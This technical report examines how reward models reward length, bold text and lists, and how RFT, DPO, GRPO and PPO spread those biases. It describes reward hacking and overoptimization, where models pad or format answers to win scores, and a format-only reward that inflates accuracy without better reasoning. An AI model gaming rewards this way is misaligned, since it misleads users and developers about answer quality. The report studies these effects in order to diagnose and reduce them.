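The main early evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO, using three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write both better and worse replies, for example by being asked to be unhelpful for the worse ones.

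| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left after controlling for length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers measured the correlations among eight answers to the same prompt, so these are the within-prompt values the selection formula uses. On WebGPT, the best of eight answers would be about one standard deviation longer than average.

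The reward models relied on length far more than the preference data justified. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close together, which suggests that the models learned little from those pairs. When the scores differed strongly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where the data favored the shorter one. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns the models could easily learn.

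To control for length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO lengthened answers so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. In a second run, the researchers tripled the KL penalty, which kept answer lengths closer to those before training. The share of the reward gain that remained after controlling for length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack answers were already near the length limit before training, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

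One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a paragraph that also covered discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with no learned reward model at all. The reward was

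$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler comparison, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Language models acting as simulated human raters then compared each method's answers with ordinary SFT answers. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

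| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

PPO with the length reward came within two percentage points of PPO with the learned reward on all three datasets. The learned reward models therefore added little that these raters could detect. A preference for length among the raters may explain part of this result but not all of it, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the answers from length-only PPO and still did worse. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged the model from reaching the target length through repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive answers.

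Keeping the longest of eight answers is best-of-n with length as the score, so the result can be used to make a rough estimate of how RFT with the learned reward would have changed length. If lengths are approximately normal, choosing by reward adds $\rho$ times as many tokens as choosing by length, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length. For WebGPT, this adds 0.72 × 41, or about 30 tokens, which brings the average length to 130. The same calculation gives averages of about 228 tokens for Stack and 98 for RLCD. If the model learned to reproduce the selected answers perfectly, one round of best-of-eight RFT would therefore lengthen RLCD answers about as much as PPO did, but would lengthen WebGPT answers much less than PPO did.

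DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. It used the same preference data but no separate reward model, so the length bias can come from the preferences themselves.

The best evidence that the reward causes the verbosity comes from changing either the reward or the training method while keeping the other fixed. Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO, including a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty and leaving long answers out of the updates. Some runs failed to improve the reward, but every run that did improve it still produced longer answers than the SFT model.

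Changing the reward had a larger effect. On Stack, the researchers rebalanced the preference data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO then shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148. The simulated raters preferred these answers to those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the same rebalancing left the correlation at 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, rebalancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Scores from a separate reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO with that reward did not lengthen answers. These results match the covariance formula, at least in direction.

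### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* first examined existing preference data for similar biases in formatting. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a chatbot site, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Both the users and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, while the users did not.

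The biases were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 rated specific qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers suggest that asking about specific qualities reduced the influence of formatting on the ratings.

These differences alone don't establish bias, since longer or better-organized answers may be better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark paper on unnecessary length, cites an analysis that attributes long answers' higher win rates mainly to the extra information they contain. It also cites evidence that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

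*From Lists to Emojis* separated formatting from content by taking answers with a given feature and removing only that feature, which gave 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge should choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and called the rest ties. For lists, the figures were 44.5% and 2.5%. Four open models showed the following win rates, with a tie counted as half a win.

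| Model | Bold version | List version |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% |

A high win rate in this test means that a preference is consistent, but the preference could still be weak. A reward model that added a tiny bonus for bold text would score the bold version higher every time, because the two answers are otherwise identical. The same bonus would rarely change which answer scored higher if the answers had different content.

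Some published examples show formatting outweighing content. GPT-4 ranked one answer about the length of a building's shadow below a more rigorous one, then reversed the ranking after the researchers added bold text to the weaker answer. In another example, the task was to choose a headline's category from a fixed list. The preferred answer gave the category and then repeated the headline, while the rejected answer gave only the category. A program that accepts only a category name would have rejected the preferred answer, so this kind of preference can also reduce format adherence.

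Reward models can learn these biases from very little data. The researchers removed every UltraFeedback pair in which an answer contained a list or bold text, which left a reward model nearly neutral on lists, with a win rate of 51%. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the otherwise identical rejected answer did not. Adding about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the dataset, raised the win rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%. Bias was easier to create here than it would be with ordinary, noisier preference data, because the added pairs differed only in formatting and nothing in the remaining data contradicted them.

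The researchers then used these reward models for best-of-n sampling, without any fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-it, which already used a lot of formatting, answered prompts from AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback at a temperature of 1, and four reward models selected the best answers. As $n$ grew, all four selected more answers with lists and bold text. The reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs raised the share of answers with lists from 57.1% to 64.4% and the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%.

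These shifts are moderate, given that this reward model chose the list version in 80% of paired tests and the bold version in 83%. If the starting shares come from single samples, a bonus of about 0.5 standard deviations would explain the increase in lists under the earlier two-sample formula, and about 0.7 would explain the increase in bold text. With more samples, smaller bonuses would be enough.

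The baseline reward model was almost neutral on lists in the paired test, but its selections also contained more lists as $n$ grew. Lists probably accompanied something else it rewarded, such as length or better organization. Selection can therefore increase formatting even when the reward model has no direct preference for it, as the covariance formula predicts.

### When more samples make answers worse

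A biased reward can make answers worse as well as longer. As optimization gets stronger, true quality first rises with the score, then falls while the score keeps improving, a pattern researchers call overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the main measurements to Gao and colleagues, who found in 2022 that the gap between score and quality grows predictably. It also reports that later work found similar declines with DPO, and that Khalaf and colleagues showed this rise and fall in quality is inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n.

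The normal model used so far doesn't produce such a decline, because quality keeps improving with more samples as long as it is positively correlated with the score. Quality can fall only if the reward model's scores are badly wrong for the highest-scoring answers.

Suppose that 99% of a model's answers receive a score equal to their quality, which follows a standard normal distribution. The other 1% are padded answers that are one standard deviation worse than average but outscore every ordinary answer. A padded answer wins whenever the sample includes one, so the expected quality of the winner is

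$$Q_n = 0.99^n\, e_n - (1 - 0.99^n)$$

| Samples per prompt | Chance that a padded answer wins | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.71 |

In this invented case, 16 samples gives the highest quality in the table. At 256 samples, choosing the highest-scoring answer is worse than choosing at random. A developer who tracked only the score would see it rise throughout. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers would also make padded answers much more common in the next round, so quality could start to fall at a lower sample count.

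Developers can combine several reward models to reduce the chance that one model's mistake decides which response is selected. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied such ensembles. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) points out that ensembles can't isolate and remove an individual feature. Averaging won't remove a length bias that all the models share.

Averaging scores from several reward models can even strengthen the link between score and length. Suppose each model's score is the sum of quality, a length bonus and a random error, all independent, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 1. A single model's score then has a correlation of 0.33 with length. Averaging four models with the same bonus but independent errors raises that correlation to 0.41, because it reduces the error but not the bonus. The average is still a better guide to quality than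 any single score, but choosing answers by it would lengthen them more.

### Do current reward models still favor length?

The reward models in *A Long Way to Go* were weak by later standards, and developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They used school-level mathematics problems, for which an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words).

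A reward model without length bias should prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. All five models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy, so it was evidently responding to the extra words. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for verbosity had gone too far.

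This makes it hard to attribute all verbosity to the reward. If a reward model penalizes length, the covariance formula predicts that best-of-n will shorten answers. Developers who see longer answers with such a model have to either find another cause or show that the model treats length differently on ordinary prompts than on mathematics problems. The second possibility is plausible because the test used deliberately padded solutions and did not cover open-ended questions, where completeness is harder to distinguish from padding.

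He, Wu and colleagues (2026) still found evidence of rewards for padding. In *RewardExplainer*, they trained a language model to describe what a reward model responds to, and checked each description by adding the feature to low-scoring answers and removing it from high-scoring ones. From 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspected biases, including biases toward repetitive padding and toward related topics that the user hadn't asked about. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the longer answer gives 70% and then brings up precision and recall. RM-Mistral-7B also tended to reward direct answers with little digression, so it didn't always favor extra material.

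He and colleagues also tested three reward models on a benchmark for resistance to such tricks. FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B both scored 70.2%, and a newer Skywork model scored 76.9%. All three did worst in the benchmark's off-topic category, scoring 53.5%, 47.4% and 69.0%, respectively. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five style biases in reward models, including length and bold text.

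*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the reward used in training can change the length of a model's answers. The researchers used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, and in some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared in the runs without the penalty.

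Better reward models would also leave other reward signals unchanged, such as the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, which reward coverage.

### One reward, different outputs

The main objection is that different training methods can produce different outputs from the same reward. For example, *From Lists to Emojis* trained one SFT model in three ways, each time with the reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. Offline DPO sampled answers to all 60,000 prompts from the starting model. Iterative DPO divided the prompts into three batches and sampled each batch from the latest model. PPO sampled continuously.

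| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The reward cannot explain these differences, because it was the same in every run. Similarly, in *A Long Way to Go*, training with a length reward improved win rates on WebGPT and RLCD, while selecting the longest of eight answers improved them little or not at all. The two scoring rules weren't identical, since the training reward had a target length, but both scored answers almost entirely on length.

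Proponents of the reward explanation can reply that all three methods moved the policy in the direction the reward favored. The covariance formula predicts the direction of change, while the amount depends on how far each method moves the policy. Iterative DPO may have moved it further than offline DPO. Testing this would require comparing the methods at the same KL divergence, but the published results don't include those figures.

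Differences in how strongly each method optimized the reward can't be the full explanation, however. PPO and offline DPO produced almost the same share of answers with lists, but PPO produced more than five times as many answers with bold text.

The sampling procedure probably explains this. Only 0.37% of the starting model's answers contained bold text. With five samples per prompt, as in the DPO setup, the chance of at least one bold answer is $1 - 0.9963^5$, or about 1.8%. Offline DPO therefore had few chances to learn that the reward model favored bold text. Methods that resample from the latest model can make a rare feature slightly more common, so it appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. Lists were common from the start, so all three methods could learn about them.

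Under this explanation, the reward is still central, because resampling would not have spread bold text unless the reward favored it, but the method also affects which of the reward's biases reach the final model. The same reasoning applies to RFT. One round of sampling from the starting model can amplify the model's common habits but will barely affect rare ones, while repeated rounds with fresh samples behave more like iterative DPO.

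All three methods lowered the probability of some low-scoring answers but still increased the use of lists and bold text. This suggests that learning from low-scoring answers is not enough to prevent the problem. The experiment did not include RFT, so it doesn't show whether training only on high-scoring answers would have produced more formatting or less.

The reward explains format errors less well than it explains verbosity. A biased score can cause format errors when it favors something that breaks the required format, as with the repeated headline. But when the score is unrelated to an error, selection leaves the error rate roughly unchanged, so any increase after fine-tuning must come from the training step.

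## The case that training only on winners causes the format errors

RFT raises the probability of every token in a selected answer, including any padding or formatting mistake. DPO and GRPO also use a negative signal from the losing answers, so they can directly discourage flaws that appear there. On this view, RFT's format errors come from the lack of such a signal. Another argument is that samples drawn once from the starting model can't contain the mistakes the model will make after training.

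### What each update learns from a missing line

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of 17 and 25 and requires a final line with the result. One answer says that the sum is 42 and then adds the line "Answer: 42". The other ends after the same first sentence. The two are identical until the model either starts the answer line or produces the stop token, which ends the answer.

Leaving out clipping and KL penalties, the three methods change the model's parameters in these directions:

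$$\begin{aligned}
\text{RFT:}\quad & \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\\
\text{DPO:}\quad & \beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\\
\text{GRPO:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\hat r$ stands for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to an answer.

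Each of these gradients is a sum over an answer's tokens. If the complete answer is the winner, each token of the shared sentence appears in the DPO update once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel exactly. The remaining terms raise the probability of the answer line and lower the probability of stopping early. GRPO does the same if the verifier gives the complete answer 1 and the other 0, because their advantages are then +1 and −1, though the cancellation is exact only if the loss gives every token equal weight. RFT on the complete answer also raises the probability of the shared sentence, so the answer line makes up only a few of the tokens it trains on.

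RFT still discourages stopping early, because probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of the answer line lowers the probability of everything else. But this pressure fades quickly. Let $p$ be the probability of starting the answer line, and suppose that stopping is the only alternative. The push on the gap between the two tokens' raw scores is $1-p$ for RFT on complete answers. For GRPO with large groups, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ on average. For DPO on a fixed set of pairs that contrast complete answers with ones that stop early, it is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ after dividing by $\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the increase in the log-odds of the answer line since training began. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and an initial $p$ of 77%.

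| Method | Push at 77% | Push at 99% | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.23 | 0.01 | 96% |
| GRPO | 0.42 | 0.10 | 76% |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.42 | 17% |

Each method has its own learning rate, so only the declines are comparable. RFT can correct most of a common format error, but its training signal is weak for the last few percent. Online DPO would also slow down, because it needs fresh pairs in which one answer has the line and the other lacks it. Such pairs fall from 35% of all pairs at the start to 2% once 99% of answers have the line.

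All of this holds only if the two answers get different scores. If the verifier checks only for the number 42, both count as correct. RFT may then train on either, and GRPO gives both an advantage of zero. A negative signal therefore removes only the flaws that the score penalizes. If the flawed answer is preferred, as padded answer A was in the example about the sky, DPO also makes padding more likely.

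The gradients don't show that RFT makes unscored errors more common, either. If 77% of the selected answers have the line, each of them raises its score in proportion to 0.23, while each of the other 23% lowers it in proportion to 0.77, so the two effects cancel. This agrees with the earlier result that selection leaves unscored errors in place. In a small sample the balance is only approximate, and a model that makes several passes over the same answers can learn their accidental features.

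### Errors that appear only after training

A fixed training set cannot correct a habit that the model acquires during training. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports an example from training Qwen3-4B-Base with RFT. In the first runs, the loss left out the stop token, so the model was not trained to end its answers. The share of validation answers that reached the token limit rose to 36%. The verifier had rejected answers that reached the limit, so the training data contained no examples of this failure.

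A method that sampled from the current model would have produced such answers and given them a score of zero. Chaudhry fixed the problem more simply, by putting the stop token back into the loss and restarting. The final RFT models reached the limit on 2.0% to 3.1% of test problems, compared with 4.3% for the base model.

A training method can use fresh samples without a negative signal, and vice versa. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) sorted the common methods by which of these they use, and called the negative signal a "negative gradient".

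| | Winners only | Winners and losers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed samples | offline best-of-n, supervised training on preferred answers | DPO |
| Fresh samples | online best-of-n, RAFT, ReST | PPO, REINFORCE |

REINFORCE is related to PPO but simpler, and it makes one update per sampled answer. GRPO and online DPO belong in the same cell as PPO and REINFORCE.

Tajwar and colleagues first studied when fresh samples matter in a toy problem, where an answer is a string of ten tokens and the reward is known exactly. They compared a reward that peaked at tokens the starting policy rarely produced with one that peaked at tokens it often produced. Online best-of-n did better with fresher samples in both cases, but stale samples hurt performance much less when the best tokens were already common.

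They then fine-tuned language models on artificial preferences about length. When the preferences favored the shortest answers, PPO learned faster with fresher samples. When they favored answers close to the dataset's average of 203 tokens, freshness made little difference. Freshness mattered most when the researchers also made the preference data unrepresentative by shortening 95% of the answers. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fresher samples led to higher rewards both for REINFORCE and for a method that trains on reward-weighted answers without a negative signal.

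Reusing samples also hurt best-of-n more than PPO. Best-of-n did better with two updates per batch than with one, but worse with many more, while PPO did about as well with eight as with one. Tajwar and colleagues explain that imitating old samples keeps pulling the model back towards the policy that generated them. PPO ignores samples that have become too unlike the current policy.

They conclude that methods with fresh samples, a negative gradient or both tend to outperform methods with neither, and that the two complement each other. They attribute the difference to how each loss distributes probability. Supervised training pushes the model to spread probability across all the good answers. Methods with a negative gradient or fresh samples can concentrate it on a few of them, which moves probability away from bad answers faster.

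These results suggest that RFT should work well for a layout the model already uses most of the time, and less well for one it rarely produces or for getting short answers from a habitually wordy model. However, the experiments measured reward and length and didn't test whether answers followed a required structure.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) provide a smaller piece of evidence in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They found supervised training on preference data consistently less effective than DPO, measured by how often a model scored the better of two legal answers higher. DPO trains for exactly that comparison, so we can infer little from the result about the answers a model would write.

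### GRPO and RFT on the same problems

Chaudhry's main experiment is a closer test, because both methods used the same prompts and verifier. The task is a chain of operations on whole numbers. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, which is 652. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and end with an answer line.

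The training prompts came in three sets: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts. Each method had three runs on each set. For RFT, the base model wrote 192 answers to each prompt, and the model then trained on every distinct correct one. GRPO sampled eight answers to each of eight prompts at every one of 300 steps. Both methods therefore had 19,200 sampled answers on each of the easy and mixed sets, but on the 73-problem set RFT had 14,016 and GRPO had 19,200.

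Chaudhry tuned RFT more than GRPO. On each prompt set, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of training passes for RFT, 27 runs in all, and kept the best. For GRPO, Chaudhry used one recipe from earlier work without searching for better settings. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token, and the share of answers that the 4,352-token limit cut off. The harder problems use wider ranges and longer chains than any in training.

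| | Test accuracy | Cut off, test | Cut off, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| RFT, easy prompts | 65.9% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| RFT, selected prompts | 66.9% | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| GRPO, selected prompts | 77.8% | 7.6% | 34.8% |

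GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on the test problems. To separate the effect of fresh samples, Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the selected prompts, with the second and third rounds sampling from the latest model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This may overstate the benefit of fresh samples, because the three-round version also trained on more answers and for more steps. Running the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

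The remaining 7.7 points don't isolate the effect of the negative signal, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and saw more answers. RFT's training data was also mostly easy, while most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. Hard problems made up a third of the prompts in the mixed set but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. Chaudhry describes more direct evidence for the negative signal from 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues. They separated rewards for correct answers from penalties for incorrect ones and found that penalties alone often matched GRPO.

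The results on format are less favorable to the argument than those on accuracy. At a sampling temperature of 1, 77% of the base model's answers gave the result on an answer line or in a box. RFT raised this to between 82% and 85%, even though the verifier accepted a correct number anywhere in the answer. Selection probably favored the format indirectly, because the verifier rejected any answer that reached the token limit, and those answers had no answer line. Training only on winners therefore reduced both missing answer lines and cut-off answers in this case.

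In a separate run, GRPO with a reward for format alone raised the answer-line rate to 99%. This doesn't show that GRPO teaches format better than RFT, because the run changed the reward as well as the method. The fair comparison would be with the GRPO runs that rewarded correct results, but Chaudhry doesn't report their answer-line rate. Those runs probably didn't eliminate the error, since an answer without the line still earned full reward if its number was right.

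The format-only run also shows that gains from formatting can easily be mistaken for gains in reasoning. Average accuracy over eight sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than with single-round RFT, which reached 51.2% to 54.4%. But accuracy under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, fell to 63.7%, below the base model's. Chaudhry concludes that the improvement in RFT's sampled accuracy could come from formatting.

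The length results count against this argument. GRPO's answers were longer than RFT's on the mixed and selected prompts, and they reached the token limit more often in all three comparisons. Cut-off answers contained no final result, so they were format failures too. GRPO kept these answers in the loss with a reward of zero, which gave it a negative signal against the error. That signal wasn't enough, especially on the harder problems, where the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of the answers in individual runs.

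GRPO would still lead RFT in test accuracy by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off RFT answer counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, so truncation can't explain the whole gap. A developer with a strict limit on output length might still prefer RFT for problems outside the training range.

### Two attempts to enforce a format

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, studied a task with a strict output format. A model sees a user's viewing history and a set of candidate videos, all written as codes, and has to explain its reasoning before listing the ten best candidates by number. Before fine-tuning, on the main test with 30 candidates, a model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to produce a valid list for 17.5% of users, and one with 8 billion failed for 37.5%. In these cases, a second prompt was needed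 to extract a list. Both models also often returned the candidates in their original order.

Supervised training on about 11,000 answers from a stronger model reduced the share of outputs without a valid list to 0.5% for both models. It also stopped them from copying the input order. The training data contained only well-formed answers, with no negative examples. This is good evidence that winners alone can teach a format, at least when they all follow it and come from a stronger model.

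The researchers then applied RFT to these supervised models. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a program kept the first one that finished its reasoning, gave a valid list, didn't copy the input order and put the video the user had engaged with at the top. About 32% of the 6,000 prompts yielded a usable answer. For the smaller model, that share was 62% with ten candidate videos but 13% with a hundred.

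The next table shows the average score over 400 users. The score is 1 if the right video comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, and so on down to 0 if it comes below fifth.

| Training | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| Supervised, then RFT | 0.223 | 0.211 |
| Supervised, then GRPO with a reward only for first place | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Supervised, then GRPO with the graded score as reward | 0.231 | 0.277 |

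RFT did not improve the smaller model and made the larger one worse. GRPO, which gave zero reward to any answer with an invalid list, clearly improved on supervised training only for the larger model with the graded reward. The gain disappeared when GRPO rewarded only first place, which is close to RFT's rule for keeping an answer. The negative signal was therefore not enough, and GRPO also needed a reward that distinguished a near miss from a complete failure.

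None of this shows that RFT damaged the format. After RFT, the larger model gave a valid list on its first attempt for all 400 users, and the smaller one failed to do so for 0.3% of them. The GRPO models failed for between 0.3% and 1.0%. The format was almost perfect before either method was applied, so we can't tell from Tang and colleagues' results which method repairs it better.

The Ling Team at Ant Group (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, used negative examples to repair format. Its models had already been through supervised training and DPO, but their answers still had structural problems and didn't always follow formatting instructions. This counts against the simple claim that format errors come from training only on winners, because DPO had already been lowering the probability of worse answers. DPO may have left these errors in place because ordinary preference pairs differ in many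 ways at once, and the score that ranks them may give little weight to layout.

The team added another stage of DPO on pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, like the pair with the missing answer line, and restricted the loss to the formatting tokens. The answer-line pair wouldn't need this restriction, because the shared sentence comes before the difference and its gradients cancel. If the formatting differs earlier, the same words follow different text in the two answers, and their gradients no longer cancel. Without the restriction, DPO could then make sound reasoning less likely just because it appeared in the rejected answer.

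Scores rose on all seven benchmarks in the team's comparison. The largest gain was on questions from China's university entrance exam, with scores of 51.65 after supervised training, 57.14 after DPO and 63.74 after the format stage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the format stage raised the score only from 80.16 to 80.62. The team attributes the gains to fewer penalties for format errors, but it does not report a measure of format adherence. It also reports no run that imitated only the well-formatted answers, so the negative examples may not have been necessary.

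Negative examples also carry a risk, because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser and can fall while both become less likely. If the winner's log-probability drops by one nat and the loser's by three, the loss falls as much as if the winner had gained a nat and the loser had lost one. The lost probability goes to unscored answers, which may also have format errors. In an earlier stage of DPO, the Ling Team guarded against this by adding to the DPO loss a small term with the same form as RFT's loss, which raises the probability of the chosen answers.

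### How much the losers add

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the argument. They scored several answers to each prompt with a reward model and used them to build DPO pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In some runs they kept the best answer as the winner and varied the loser, and in others they kept the worst answer as the loser and varied the winner.

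The table shows the range of results at four quality levels. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers with a judge model and corrects for length. IFEval measures format adherence more directly, because it uses programs to check instructions such as word limits.

| Prompts and measure | Before DPO | Same winner, varied losers | Same loser, varied winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 33.6–36.5 | 25.8–36.5 |
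| UltraFeedback, IFEval | 74.3 | 76.0–77.4 | 75.8–77.4 |
| Open Assistant 2, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 19.2–20.9 | 15.2–20.9 |
| Open Assistant 2, IFEval | 74.3 | 71.4–72.7 | 66.5–72.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the winners mattered much more than that of the losers. On IFEval, the two mattered about equally with UltraFeedback prompts, but with Open Assistant 2 prompts, every DPO model followed instructions less well than the model it started from. Having losers in the training data didn't prevent this decline, which was worst when the winners were poor.

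Pan and colleagues also examined a version of online DPO in which the winners are fixed, high-quality answers and each loser is a fresh sample from the current model. They prove that for small $\beta$ its gradient is close to that of supervised training on the winners, plus a mild penalty for departing from the reference model. The main reason is a standard identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

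If the losers are typical answers from the current model, pushing them all down has no effect on average, because their probabilities must still sum to one. With Open Assistant 2 prompts, supervised training scored 71.5 on IFEval and this form of online DPO scored 71.8. With UltraFeedback prompts, they scored 74.1 and 74.5.

In ordinary online DPO, the loser is the worse of two samples, so it does carry information, but the same identity limits how much. The winners and losers together are ordinary samples from the current model, so their gradients sum to zero on average. At the first update, every pair has the same weight, so the losers' average gradient is the exact opposite of the winners', and subtracting it doubles the step without changing its direction. In expectation, the first step of online DPO therefore points the same way as RFT on the better of two samples. Similarly, subtracting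 the group average in GRPO rescales the expected update for a prompt but doesn't change its direction.

Training on losers must then help in practice for other reasons. Losers make each update less noisy, because whatever the winner and loser share cancels out. They also matter more once the samples are stale and the identity no longer holds. Chaudhry's single-round RFT trained for between 1,664 and 6,920 steps on answers from the base model, so the identity held only at the start. The argument is therefore stronger against RFT on a fixed set of samples than against training only on winners.

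Pan and colleagues' results are also compatible with the Ling Team's, because Pan's team varied the overall quality of the losers and didn't test pairs that differ only in format. A loser that is bad overall gives little information about any particular flaw, such as a missing answer line, which a pair differing only in that line would isolate.

### Would a format check be enough?

Developers could instead discard every answer that fails a format check and then choose the best of the rest. Every winner would then have an answer line, so training on the winners would consistently push the model towards the format. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, training supervised models to imitate valid answers removed nearly all the invalid ones, which suggests that this approach can work very well.

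The check can select compliant answers only if the model produces some. If a model follows a format 77% of the time, 16 samples will almost always include one that complies. If it follows the format 10% of the time, all 16 samples fail on 19% of prompts, and those prompts drop out of training. At 1%, 85% of prompts drop out. GRPO has the same problem at the start of training, because a group in which every answer fails has no differences in reward to learn from. DPO and supervised training avoid the problem if developers write the compliant answers themselves.

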